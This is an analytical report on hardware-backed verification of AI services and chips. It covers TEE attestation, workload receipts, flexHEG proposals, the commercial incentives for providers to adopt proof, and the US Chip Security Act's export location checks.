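The public demonstration runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, so it doesn't test any of this on real hardware. The 91 public tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the verification of GPU signatures, so passing them shows only that the logic works as written. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at Microsoft and Google, which is more encouraging, but a developer would still have to test the machines it plans to use. The broker also can't distinguish a genuine chip from an attacker who has extracted the chip's key.

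The hospital needs software that refuses to send anything if the report fails verification. The software can't offer a way to continue anyway, because busy staff would use it. As a result, an expired certificate or a fault at the attestation service will sometimes stop the hospital from using a safe machine. In the design by Asad and colleagues, users can check a signed list of approved machines' keys instead of a full report for every request. This saves time, but users then depend on the service that signs the list, which also runs in a TEE.

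Updates probably cause the most trouble in the long run. A GPU check fails if NVIDIA has no reference value for the installed driver or firmware, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*. The company therefore can't install a new driver until the matching value exists. Its own releases need a similar order:

1. Publish the new code and its fingerprint.
2. Tell the key broker and the customers' software to accept both versions.
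3. Replace the software on the machines.
4. Withdraw the old fingerprint.

If the company replaces the software too early, its customers' software will not connect. If it never withdraws the old fingerprint, attackers can keep exploiting the old version's flaws. For an urgent security patch, the company may have to shorten the overlap and accept that some customers will lose service for a few hours.

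### Issuing workload receipts

To issue receipts, the program that runs the model has to record each job and sign the record. Requesting a new attestation report from the processor every time would be slow, so the program can instead have a signing key attested once and sign each record with that key. Schambach and colleagues built a system that gives a machine a signing key in this way after checking its CPU and GPU reports, though it uses the key to vouch for programs rather than individual answers.

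For the hospital, each receipt could contain the number of tokens, the hash of the weights, and hashes of the question and the answer. The developers should add a random number to the text before hashing it. Otherwise anyone who saw a receipt for a yes-or-no answer could hash both words and see which one matched. Hashes also let the provider keep receipts without keeping patient records, but the hospital then has to store the original text, or nobody can check the receipts later.

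This is manageable for a company that controls its own serving software. It is harder for a cloud company whose customers run their own software, because the company can't see inside their TEEs. The designs described earlier also use different record formats, so a hospital with three providers might need three programs to read the records. A customer checking a bill doesn't have to wait for a common format and could start with the providers that already publish their code.

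### Accounting for every chip

Receipts alone can't account for every chip, because the operator can still run jobs in software that doesn't issue them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests that software checks may be enough for regulation within one country, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat them.

Their stronger proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It combines the separate processor and protective enclosure mentioned earlier, and the processor checks that the accelerator follows agreed rules. There are four ways to add such functions. The times in the table come from Petrie and Aarne and from Forecasting AI Futures' *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, an early 2026 blog post that draws on their work and on an earlier think-tank study.

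| Method | Time needed | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Software on existing chips | Available now in part | Weak against an owner who can tamper with the machine or run other software |
| New firmware on existing chips | Months for a basic version | Harder to replace, but open to physical attack |
| Devices added to existing servers | About 2–4 years | Better, if the owner can't disconnect or bypass the device |
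| New chips | 3.7–7.9 years | Strongest |

Firmware is harder to tamper with than ordinary software because many chips run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Adding the new functions to these chips therefore requires the manufacturer's help. An attacker with physical access may still bypass the signature check by disturbing the chip's voltage at the exact moment the check runs.

A network card is a promising place for a monitoring device because it handles all the data an accelerator exchanges with other servers. Amazon already fits its own network cards to some NVIDIA systems, so replacing the standard cards is practical. But little data from a job that stays inside one server passes through the card. Monitoring such a job would require the card to read the GPU's memory, which NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks. An operator that wants both private inference and this kind of monitoring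 would therefore need NVIDIA to make changes.

For new chips, Petrie and Aarne add the time to change the designs to the time before older chips are no longer useful for frontier AI:

(1 to 4 years) + (2.7 to 3.9 years) = 3.7 to 7.9 years

If chip makers began in January 2027, the change would be complete at the leading AI developers between late 2030 and the end of 2034. These developers replace their chips quickly, but a university might keep its old accelerators for years longer, and full compute accounting has to include those accelerators.

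Petrie and Aarne also guess that AI developers would accept 1–2% extra cost normally, 5% to satisfy regulations, and 20% if senior leaders strongly supported the idea. The overhead of well-configured inference in confidential mode is already close to the lowest figure. The overhead of confidential training is mostly higher, even before adding the cost of a new processor or enclosure.

In the first flexHEG report, Petrie and colleagues expected companies to adopt better hardware security to protect their models and data, starting with simple physical measures such as locks, seals and cameras. They suggested that once a design was proven, governments could require it in certain data centres, such as those running export-controlled models abroad. International agreements might later extend its use.

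The first part of that sketch has partly come true. In April 2025 the flexHEG paper still treated confidential mode across several GPUs as a future feature, and Blackwell now supports it. But the companies adopting it want to protect data, which doesn't require a processor that monitors their own work. The next part looks less certain because the sketch relied on a US export framework that the government said in May 2025 it would rescind.

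The flexHEG programme seems to be dormant. It received about $4 million from two funders in November 2024 and demonstrated an early prototype that month. By early 2026, according to a post on Forecasting AI Futures, there were "no active flexHEG projects", and progress appeared to have stalled for lack of money and reasons to adopt the technology. Its author had consulted Evan Miyazono, whom the flexHEG report also thanks for his comments.

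The British research agency ARIA commissioned the flexHEG reports, which set a target of large-scale deployment by 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* now describes a programme built around mathematical methods for proving that software is correct, although the programme's director, Nora Ammann, co-wrote the flexHEG reports. In IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, she and David Dalrymple, another flexHEG co-author, call for a publicly backed research programme. Two start-ups, Tamper Sec and Earendil, are developing tamper protection for AI servers. An operator that wants to account for all its chips before 2030 will probably have to combine software receipts with inspections, seals and a register of chips.

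## Commercial incentives to adopt or refuse

Unless a law requires it, most companies will take these steps only if they expect to profit. The argument that they will goes back to the economist George Akerlof, who in 1970 described a used-car market where buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, or "lemons". Buyers offer the price of an average car, owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, and the average quality of cars for sale falls. For AI services, the argument has four premises: buyers can't tell honest providers from dishonest ones, proof would separate them, buyers would pay more for a proven service, and the extra revenue would cover the cost of the proof.

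How much buyers would pay depends on how suspicious they are. Suppose a million tokens from the advertised model are worth $10 to the hospital, and a million from a cheaper substitute are worth $4. If the hospital thinks that a share *x* of providers cheat, but can't tell which, it should pay at most:

10(1 − *x*) + 4*x* = 10 − 6*x* dollars

If 30% of providers cheat, the hospital will pay $8.20. An honest provider with costs of $9 would have to leave the market, but if it could prove its honesty, it could charge up to $10, or 22% more. If only 5% cheat, the hospital will already pay $9.70, and proof adds just 3%. A 15% premium makes sense only if the hospital believes that at least about 22% of providers cheat. That is plausible for resellers, since Lin and colleagues found overcharging at two of the ten gateways they tested, but few customers would believe it of the largest AI developers.

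In theory, attestation should spread even if no one demands it. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, summarise the standard result: if disclosure is free and buyers can check it, the best sellers disclose, buyers start to suspect the rest, and the next best then disclose too, until only the worst stay silent. But the paper adds that real sellers often disclose only favourable information or make the rest hard to understand. A provider could, for example, attest its processors but not the model's weights. Buyers also can't conclude much from a missing attestation report, which may have nothing to do with dishonesty. Google and Amazon, for instance, run models on their own chips, which don't fit the GPU TEEs now on sale.

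### What proof would have to earn

A hypothetical provider earns $100 million a year, $20 million of it from customers who want proof. Confidential mode reduces its throughput by 5%, and the engineering costs $2 million a year. Its machines are always busy, so its sales also fall by 5%.

If the provider offers verification only to the fifth of its customers who want it, it loses $1 million in sales and spends $2 million on engineering. To recover the $3 million, it has to charge those customers 15% more. If it applies verification to everyone, it loses $5 million in sales, which brings the total cost to $7 million with engineering. If the other customers refuse to pay extra, those who want verification have to pay 35% more.

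With *R* for revenue, *q* for the share of revenue from customers who want proof, *c* for the loss of throughput and *E* for the engineering cost, the premiums are:

- offered only to those customers: *c* + *E* ÷ (*qR*)
- applied to everyone: (*c* + *E* ÷ *R*) ÷ *q*

| Change to the example | Premium if offered to the fifth alone | Premium if applied to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 35% |
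| Throughput loss of 1% | 11% | 15% |
| Throughput loss of 20% | 30% | 110% |
| Engineering cost spread over four years | 7.5% | 27.5% |
| Revenue of $1 billion | 6% | 26% |
| Revenue of $10 million | 105% | 125% |

Better software matters most to a provider that wants to protect all its customers, because the throughput loss then applies to everything it sells. For a small provider, the engineering cost is the deciding factor. This is a problem for the lemons argument, because unknown sellers gain the most from proving their honesty but are the least able to afford it. Shared open-source software lowers their costs but exposes them all to the same flaws.

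The table leaves out the cost of not being able to move spare machines freely between two separate fleets. If the confidential machines are busy 50% of the time instead of 60%, the provider needs 20% more of them for the same work, which could easily cost more than the throughput loss.

The provider could also keep its prices the same and hope to win new customers. If it makes 40 cents of profit per dollar on ordinary sales and 35 cents on verified sales, it needs about $8.6 million in new verified sales to recover the $3 million. That seems more realistic than a 15% surcharge if some customers currently refuse to send their data.

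### What customers say they would pay

In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) estimated how much consumers would pay for privacy. In the study, 1,999 US adults who use AI assistants each made six choices between hypothetical subscription plans. The plans differed in price, whether people reviewed conversations, whether the company trained its model on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou estimated that users would pay most to keep human reviewers out of their conversations, at $11.20 a month.

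This figure is for privacy itself, because the plans presented the privacy as a fact. Proof that a provider keeps its privacy promise should be worth less. Someone who values privacy at $11.20 and thinks the promise has a 10% chance of being false should pay at most $1.12 for proof. A 15% premium on a $20 subscription is $3, which makes sense only if that user thinks the promise is at least 27% likely to be false. Many users also pay nothing now. Only 32% of ChatGPT users in Zou's survey had any kind of paid plan.

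*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) describes an experiment that is closer to the question of proof. Participants bid for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak. The average bid was close to what theory predicted, and people who used the personalised AI tended to overpay. These results are encouraging, but the label removed all doubt, which an attestation report doesn't do. Participants could also easily calculate the cost of a leak, while the hospital can't easily put a price on a leak of patient records.

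The main evidence on businesses is the IDC survey of confidential computing mentioned earlier, which *Unlocking the Future of Data Security* (Bues, 2025) describes in more detail. In July 2025, IDC questioned 600 IT leaders who worked with confidential or regulated data every week. Half came from finance, healthcare and government, where 37%, 29% and 21% respectively used the technology in production. In all other industries, 8% did. The Confidential Computing Consortium, which promotes the technology, sponsored the survey, so even 8% may be too high for business as a whole.

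The respondents' complaints are probably more informative than the adoption figures, since the sponsor had no reason to exaggerate them. Most respondents named the difficulty of validating attestation (84.5%), the lack of proven examples (78%), a shortage of skilled staff (75%) and lock-in to one cloud company (68%) as obstacles, while only 21% named slower performance. If these answers are representative, software that checks attestation reports automatically would increase adoption more than faster chips would.

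### What customers buy

OpenRouter is useful for gauging demand because its customers can easily switch providers. Miller estimates that TEE-based providers together handle at most 0.5% of its roughly 25 trillion daily tokens. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) lists the 15 largest providers on 27 November by tokens and by estimated revenue, and neither list includes a specialist in private inference.

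The share has been higher at times. According to Vantage, Phala's traffic grew from about 3 billion tokens a day in July to 261 billion on 18 September, or 1.4% of OpenRouter's total. The share had fallen to 0.1–0.3% by early November. The reason for the spike is unclear, and a cheap or popular model could explain it as well as privacy could.

The sums were small too. Vantage's daily estimates of Phala's billings add up to about $310,000 for October, or less than $4 million a year. Engineering at $2 million a year would take more than half of that. The estimates are rough, though: for 26 August, one Vantage page lists $20,500 and another lists $60,300.

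OpenRouter's figures probably understate demand. Customers who care most about privacy may buy directly from Phala, NEAR AI or Tinfoil, because a reseller can normally read their prompts. The figures also exclude Apple's and WhatsApp's services, which many more people use without choosing or paying for a TEE. But very few developers who can compare providers side by side choose the attested ones.

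Phala lost nearly all its OpenRouter traffic within a day in November, too suddenly for thousands of customers to have changed their minds. The loss shows that a marketplace can cut off a provider's traffic. Ordinary providers faced the same penalty. Atlas Cloud, for example, lost all its traffic in a week. GMI Cloud had estimated billings of $163,000 a day in late August.

Fear of such a loss could give the hypothetical provider a stronger incentive to verify than a higher price would. Suppose removal from its main marketplace would cost it a year's profit of $40 million. Spending $7 million a year to verify everything would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of removal by 17.5 percentage points. A cut that large seems unlikely, because Phala sold attestation and still lost its traffic.

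### Promises, tests and reputation

A provider can reassure most customers for much less than $3 million. Many ordinary providers on OpenRouter, including Microsoft's Azure and Together AI, have labels for zero data retention and no training. Atlas Cloud had both labels. They cost almost nothing to offer, and until November customers had little reason to doubt them.

After the Dragos study, OpenRouter chose to improve the labels with its own tests. It also keeps a public list of providers' incident reports, which began with reports from Novita, Phala and Together. OpenRouter says that it told affected users directly, but that some affected providers have published nothing. A new customer therefore still can't look up every provider's record. Even so, one marketplace's tests cost far less than attestation at a hundred providers, and they cover providers whose chips have no TEE.

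Reputation is the other substitute. Suppose the invented provider could save $5 million a year by secretly serving a cheaper model, but would lose $40 million in profit if customers found out. Cheating pays only if the chance of discovery is below 12.5%. A customer who understands this may reasonably trust a large provider without proof, but has less reason to trust an anonymous seller, who has much less to lose.

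Large developers also start with public trust, without having to offer proof. In Zou's survey, 54% of people who knew of ChatGPT but had never used it put it among their three most trusted assistants, and 60% did so for Google's Gemini. For Anthropic's Claude, the share was 41% among non-users and 76% among users. Proof might help a less familiar company win over people who haven't tried its product, but the best-known companies have less to gain from it.

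Simulations support the same conclusion, though they are weak evidence about people. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), language models played both expert sellers and their customers. Preventing sellers from overcharging didn't fundamentally change how the market worked, because buyers mostly protected themselves by holding out for low prices. Income was significantly higher when sellers had reputations. The result could become more relevant as AI agents start choosing services for their users.

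### Proof that few people check

Attestation separates honest sellers from dishonest ones only if somebody checks it, and sellers have made the check easy to skip. Phala's *Private Inference* tells developers to change one web address in their existing code "and you're done", and to collect the receipt's identifier "when you need proof". Most developers in a hurry will presumably change the address and never collect the identifier.

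Checks by a few customers may not protect the rest. A customer's software usually has to request the report, so the provider can tell who is checking. It could send those customers to an approved machine and everyone else to a cheaper one. If the provider couldn't tell who was checking, and one customer in 100 checked, a provider that served 300 customers from an unapproved machine would have a 95% chance of being caught (1 − 0.99^300).

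App makers are better placed than their users to do the verification. NEAR AI says that Brave, whose browser assistant runs on NEAR AI's service, does the verification itself. One engineering team can then protect all the browser's users, as long as the app refuses to continue when a check fails.

Publishing evidence also exposes the seller to criticism. *Is private inference real yet?*, a set of volunteer ratings, gave NEAR AI "Stage 1" when used with a strict client, and Phala's own models only "Stage 0". In May 2026 every Phala model was starting from a developer version of the system software that let the operator log in remotely. The reviewer could see this because Phala's attestations covered the start-up script. Staff at an ordinary provider can commonly log in to its servers too, but no public record shows it.

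A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a provider to publish as little as possible. Phala's experience suggests the commercial risk was small at first. After the rating, its traffic on OpenRouter grew more than eightyfold between July and its September peak. Its customers may not have seen the rating or may not have minded, or Phala may have fixed the problem by then. But if buyers ignore bad evidence, providers probably can't charge them much for good evidence.

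Attestation also ties a provider more closely to its chip maker. Phala's common attestation format covers several providers, including Tinfoil and NEAR AI, which makes it easier for customers to change providers but doesn't help providers change chips. A provider that has promised attested answers can't switch to a cheaper accelerator that lacks a TEE, even if its chip maker raises prices. NVIDIA has a clear incentive to promote confidential mode, because customers who depend on that mode have fewer alternatives.

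### Earlier security hardware

Computer makers have sold similar technology for more than 20 years. An industry group standardised the TPM in 2003, and millions of business laptops came with one. Windows used it to protect the keys for encrypted disks, which clearly benefited the owner. For outsiders to use a TPM's reports, somebody had to publish the correct fingerprints for a huge range of machines and firmware versions. Nobody did this on a large scale, so outside checks mostly didn't spread.

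Intel introduced SGX on desktop processors in 2015. It protected film companies' content from the PC's owner, who paid for the processor but got little from SGX beyond the ability to play some high-resolution discs. Software developers had to split their programs into trusted and untrusted parts, and at first the trusted parts of all programs on a PC shared 128 megabytes of memory. Intel began dropping SGX from new consumer processors in 2021 but kept it on servers.

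Apple's Secure Enclave did much better. This separate processor, first built into the iPhone 5s in 2013, protected the buyer's own fingerprints and payments and needed no setup. Private Cloud Compute follows the same pattern, and its cost is included in the price of the phone, not charged separately.

AI companies have a stronger reason to buy secure hardware than PC owners had, because a TEE can protect model weights that cost a great deal to train. They may well adopt it widely for this reason. If the TPM is a good guide, adoption won't give customers any evidence unless the companies also publish fingerprints and explain what each one covers.

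Forecasting AI Futures argues, more sceptically, that chip makers would already have invested more in protection against tampering if commercial incentives were strong. The post gives only about a 15% chance that tamper-evident or tamper-proof AI hardware will go on sale before 2030 for commercial reasons alone. The argument is convincing for tamper protection but applies much less to TEEs, in which NVIDIA, Intel and AMD have all invested.

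### Would verification speed up the use of AI?

The strongest commercial claim for verification is that it would enlarge the whole market. IFP's essay compares the AI market with the market for used cars before the odometer. Buyers were reluctant because they couldn't tell how worn a car was, and the odometer let sellers show them. The essay argues that developers who could prove claims about their models could similarly sell those models for critical work that customers now consider too risky.

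The best counterevidence is an experiment by Erlei and colleagues. Participants made decisions such as whether a hotel review was fake, and in each round could hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. When participants could see each system's accuracy, they avoided the bad ones much more often, which was enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. But they didn't hand over more decisions. Even those with full information gave only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and did about 20% worse than if they had delegated everything.

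IDC's survey also gives some reason to doubt the odometer argument. In finance, 87% of organisations combined sensitive data from several sources for analysis, AI training or joint projects, but only 37% used confidential computing in production. At least half were therefore doing such work without confidential computing, or with only a pilot.

Neither reply is conclusive for a hospital whose rules forbid sending readable patient records to an outside company. Its staff may already be eager to use AI, and hardware-backed proof could lead the hospital to buy a service it would otherwise refuse. The odometer argument is most persuasive for customers like this. Nobody knows how many there are, and changing the rules might help them as much as changing the hardware.

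The essay argues that companies are unlikely to develop its proposed flexHEG-style hardware on their own, and calls for a three-year public programme costing about $30 million. Odometers were also much easier to use than attestation, since any buyer could read one, but sellers still found ways to wind them back.

### Which uses pay for themselves

Private incentives are strongest where the company that pays for the evidence also benefits from it. On that basis, the uses discussed so far rank roughly as follows:

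| Use | Private incentive | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checking one's own chips for faults and altered firmware | Strong | The operator pays and benefits |
| Protecting model weights on other companies' servers | Strong | A theft could cost the developer far more than the protection |
| Private inference for customers with sensitive data | Fairly strong | Some customers would otherwise buy nothing |
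| Proving that data stayed in a country | Moderate | Customers ask for it, but many accept a contract |
| Proving which model answered | Moderate for little-known sellers, weak for large developers | Reputation is a cheaper substitute |
| Proving token counts | Weak | A spending limit or a price per character costs less |
| Proving where exported chips are | Weak | The exporter has already made the sale |
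| Accounting for all of a facility's computing | Very weak | The operator pays and the public benefits |

Foreign trade could strengthen some incentives to adopt verification. Ruiloba Portilla (2025) argues in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* that American cloud companies could attract more foreign customers if those customers could verify that their data stayed confidential. American developers could also place their models in foreign data centres with less fear of theft, and importers could show that they use chips for the declared purpose. Importers have an incentive to do this if it gets them chips sooner or more easily, but that depends more on export rules than on customers.

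### Insurers and lenders

Insurers could make adoption more attractive by charging attested companies less. Forecasting AI Futures lists insurers among those who would benefit from better evidence about hardware, and Bues mentions that auditors' concerns about ransomware and insiders can affect cyber-insurance premiums. Neither gives an example of a discount for attestation, and there is little other evidence of one. Insurers set prices from past claims, and attested AI services are too new and too few to have much of a claims record. The breaches at Phala and NEAR AI are also unlikely to have encouraged insurers to offer discounts.

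A cyber-insurance discount would also have to be large to matter. If the hypothetical provider pays $500,000 a year for cyber-insurance, a 10% discount would save it $50,000, or 2.5% of its engineering cost.

Lenders look like a better prospect, although there is no clear sign that they reward attestation either. Some cloud companies borrow against their accelerators, and the lender wants to know that the chips exist, that they work, and that the borrower hasn't pledged them to another lender. Signed reports with a unique identifier for each chip could help with all three. On a $100 million loan, cutting the interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point would save the borrower $250,000 a year. The borrower would need only regular checks of its own fleet, which NVIDIA's tool already offers free on recent chips, and not confidential mode or workload receipts. The lender would have to choose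 which chips to check and see the signed reports itself, because a borrower in trouble could leave missing chips off the list.

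## Legal requirements and resistance to them

An exporter might prefer not to check where its chips end up, because it gains little from learning that a chip it sold to a buyer in Singapore is now in Shanghai. As an invented example, suppose a location check costs the exporter $10 per chip and cuts the share of exported chips that smugglers divert from 5% to 3%. If each diverted chip does $10,000 worth of harm to other people's security, the check is worth $200 per exported chip to those people (2% of $10,000). The exporter, however, may also lose the smugglers' orders, which at $30,000 a chip come to $600 in revenue per exported chip.

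Write *b* for the company's own benefit from a check, *c* for its cost, and *e* for the benefit to everyone else. The company will adopt the check voluntarily only if *b* is greater than *c*. A law can do better than the market when:

*b* < *c* < *b* + *e*

Location checks on exported chips probably meet this condition, and compute accounting might if it became cheap enough. Checking a token bill mostly doesn't, because the customer who benefits can ask for the evidence and pay for it. A law also helps an exporter that wants to check but fears losing buyers to a less careful competitor. Much of the resistance, though, comes from the fact that an American law can't bind foreign competitors.

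### The US Chip Security Act

The main attempt at such a law is the Chip Security Act, which members of the US Congress introduced in May 2025. According to the conservative think tank American Compass, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026. Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed it and two related bills.

On 9 December 2026 the Act was not yet law, but it was in the House's final version of the annual defence bill. The Business Times expected Congress to pass it within days (*New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that a senior House Republican had released the text the day before, and that the House could vote that week. The Senate would then have to pass the same text and the president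 sign it. Support had grown after lawmakers questioned Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, about whether the company's chips had reached China through a Singapore-based customer, which denies wrongdoing.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) sets out in detail how the Act would work. Representative Bill Huizenga offered it in June, and negotiators may have changed parts of it since. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country under a US arms embargo, or to any other country the department names. The department can choose among several kinds:

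| Mechanism | Who provides the evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic audits or inventories on site | An inspector at the buyer's approved address | A buyer with advance warning can rearrange the chips |
| Periodic company statements | An American company or its subsidiary, or another organisation the department considers reliable | Depends on the company's records and honesty |
| Location signals | The chip, answering a trusted landmark server | Gives only a maximum distance, and fails if someone extracts the key |
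| Anything else that gives "significant confidence" | Whoever the department accepts | Depends on the method |

The "attestations" in the amendment are statements made by companies, and no chip has to sign anything. An American company that relies on these attestations must show that it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. Amazon could presumably do this for a data centre it runs in Malaysia. The wording is unclear about what a reliable Malaysian company would have to show.

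The June 2026 text of the Act would let the department rely on inspections and paperwork alone, although supporters and reporters often say that the Act requires location tracking. That description was closer to the truth in 2025, when the House version called for a mechanism "that permits location verification" (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). The June 2026 text also ties the requirement to the department's own recommendations in a report to Congress, so a department that disliked the law could recommend something weak.

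The deadlines are long for a problem that Congress treats as urgent. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the department would have to send Congress its report by late July 2027, then issue draft rules by late September and final rules by the end of the year. It would have until the end of 2028 to finish a first review of stronger mechanisms, and could take two more years to require them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to these periods and to the word "periodic", because an inspector who comes on a known date may find only what the owner wants to show. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point about inspections is sound, and the department could address it by requiring random or short-notice visits.

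### Whether chip makers can comply

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill and once designed chips as a physicist, says NVIDIA staff told him tracking was feasible. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review, reports that Foster remembers their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". He says they never put it in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond when the magazine asked.

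Foster's account is second-hand, and he is a politician trying to pass a bill, but there is other evidence. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that supports the Act, quotes NVIDIA as saying that software-based location checks are "technically feasible to develop". The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* describes the H100 prototype, which a small team of general software engineers built in a few weeks. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs to use Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring tool. NVIDIA now describes the tool as letting customers verify "the identity and location" of their products for government audits.

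The word "infeasible" is therefore hard to defend, at least for a rough check on honest owners. "Untested" is more accurate, because a prototype on one chip is weak evidence about a million chips whose owners may want to cheat. The Center for AI Safety replies that trade associations want validation "at a global deployment scale" before any mandate, although nobody can get that evidence without deploying the technology. A government could start gathering it with a trial in a few countries, which the June text would allow because the department may set different mechanisms for different regions and companies. The objection does not apply to inspections, which exporters and governments already carry out.

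NVIDIA's announcement is also the best evidence that legal pressure leads to adoption where market demand didn't. Fleet Intelligence had been optional, but NVIDIA made it compulsory for this group of customers the day before Huang was due to appear before Congress. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls this a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. The tool covers just over 100,000 GPUs, less than a quarter of the estimate Tavenner cites for the number smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

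### Surveillance of customers

A timing check shows the landmark's owner roughly how far away a chip is, but not what the chip is computing. Under the June text, the Commerce Department could also keep a record of every covered chip's location and current end-user, and demand the necessary information from anyone involved in selling, guarding or distributing the chip. A foreign cloud company might reasonably worry about the US government keeping a record of who uses its machines, especially if "end-user" came to include customers who rent them by the hour.

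The text addresses part of this worry by requiring the department to give priority to confidentiality and cybersecurity when it designs stronger mechanisms, and to explain how the rules apply in countries with strict privacy or data-localisation laws. But these requirements bind the agency that collects the data, and a hospital in Frankfurt couldn't easily enforce them. Collecting less data would be a better safeguard. The department could accept a signed yes or no for most chips and ask who the end-user is only after a failed check.

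### Remote shutdown and China's objections

Buyers also fear that whoever receives a chip's location reports could also control the chip remotely. This fear has a basis in Foster's original plan, which, Reuters reported, was both to track chips and to prevent them from starting up without a proper licence. In November 2026 he said he intended to propose a stricter law in the new year, under which an advanced GPU would need a licence to operate.

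The June text of the Chip Security Act says that nothing in it directs the department to require a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or anything that meaningfully undermines a chip's security. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes an earlier draft as prohibiting features that could disable a chip without due process. The June wording is weaker because it doesn't forbid the department to require such features. A plain prohibition would reassure foreign buyers more and give up little, since a timing check doesn't need the power to switch anything off. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* makes the same point about timing checks, but adds that NVIDIA sees worries about back doors and tracking as one problem, a loss of trust among overseas customers.

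China's reaction to proposals in the US Congress has given NVIDIA grounds for concern. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed for China within US export limits. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features in exported chips. NVIDIA denied that its chips had back doors, and the regulator published no technical evidence with the summons. In July 2026 Beijing also condemned the plan to add the three chip bills to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

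The Chinese government is the target of the controls, so its complaints are weak evidence about whether the technology is safe. But the summons came before any American law required tracking, so suspicion alone can hurt a chip maker's business. Publishing the source code of the location software would help more than another denial, because foreign buyers could then check what the software does.

### Buyers who go elsewhere, and rules that age badly

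Foreign customers may buy from Chinese chip makers if checks annoy them enough. The United States would then lose both the sale and the information the checks would have provided. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), former congressman Todd Tiahrt asks for a defence bill without measures that harm the AI chip industry.

*Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a letter in which industry supporters dispute that the Act would hurt sales abroad. The Act's proponents expect it to increase sales in countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia, where fear of onward smuggling makes exports harder to approve. The Act could help sales to some buyers and hurt sales to others, because a buyer who can get a licence only with a location check will probably accept the check, while a buyer who needs no licence today gains nothing from it.

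The June text requires the department to assess foreign competitors every year. The department may waive the requirements if they burden American competitiveness too much, conflict with national security and leave other export powers insufficient. It would have to send Congress a quantitative justification 30 days before issuing a waiver. A waiver could come after customers have switched to foreign competitors, and customers rarely replace a working data centre just to switch back.

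A mandate could also lock in an immature method. The Act mostly avoids this by naming several mechanisms and ordering annual reviews for three years after the first. However, the initial rules must use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, so a better method that appears six months later would have to wait for the reviews. The June text also states that nothing in it directs the department to mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware. As with kill switches, this doesn't prohibit such a mandate, but it makes an early requirement for tamper-proof enclosures less likely.

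### Buying, licensing and accepting evidence

Governments can create demand more gently, for example by buying attested services themselves. The hypothetical provider in the previous section had $20 million in sales to customers who wanted proof, and had to charge them 15% more. If a public agency brought another $20 million of business on the same terms, the provider could spread its engineering costs over twice the sales, and the premium would fall to 10%.

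US agencies already buy cryptographic products that have passed a federal testing programme, and the Defense Department has long told its buyers to get computers with a TPM where available. Outsiders could do little with TPMs, so a contract for AI services should also require published fingerprints, the software that checks them, and a block on sending data when the check fails.

Export privileges could be a stronger inducement. In 2024 the Commerce Department created a scheme that lets a foreign data centre qualify once as a trusted destination, instead of needing a licence for each shipment. Applicants give details of their security and accept visits, but the scheme was not designed around chip-signed reports. Under the June text, the department would recommend looser export rules for chips that have security mechanisms, which would give buyers a reason to want them. If 1,000 chips would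 each earn $2 an hour, a 90-day wait for a licence would cost their buyer about $4.3 million in revenue, or $4,320 per chip, far more than a $100 check. A smuggler would value the privilege just as highly, which is a reason to keep some surprise inspections.

Rules on health, finance and personal data could also reward attestation without requiring it. The hospital already works under several that come close:

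- The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, accepts approved certifications as part of the evidence that a company protects data properly. It also excuses the hospital from notifying patients of a breach if encryption made the stolen data unreadable.
- German law requires cloud services that handle health data to hold an "attestation" under a government security catalogue known as C5. This is an auditor's report on the company, and no chip signs it.
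- The specifications for Germany's national electronic patient record require a trusted execution environment that keeps the operator out by technical means. They bind the companies that run the record system, not a hospital buying an AI service.
- EU rules for banks and insurers call for encryption of data in use where necessary, or processing in a separate, protected environment if that isn't possible.

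The last two show that regulators will write requirements that a TEE can satisfy. None of the four explicitly credits an AI provider for sending its customer a valid attestation report. In the United States, NVIDIA's condition for foreign cloud companies is closer to a requirement because its records are meant for government audits, but it is a supplier's condition rather than a law.

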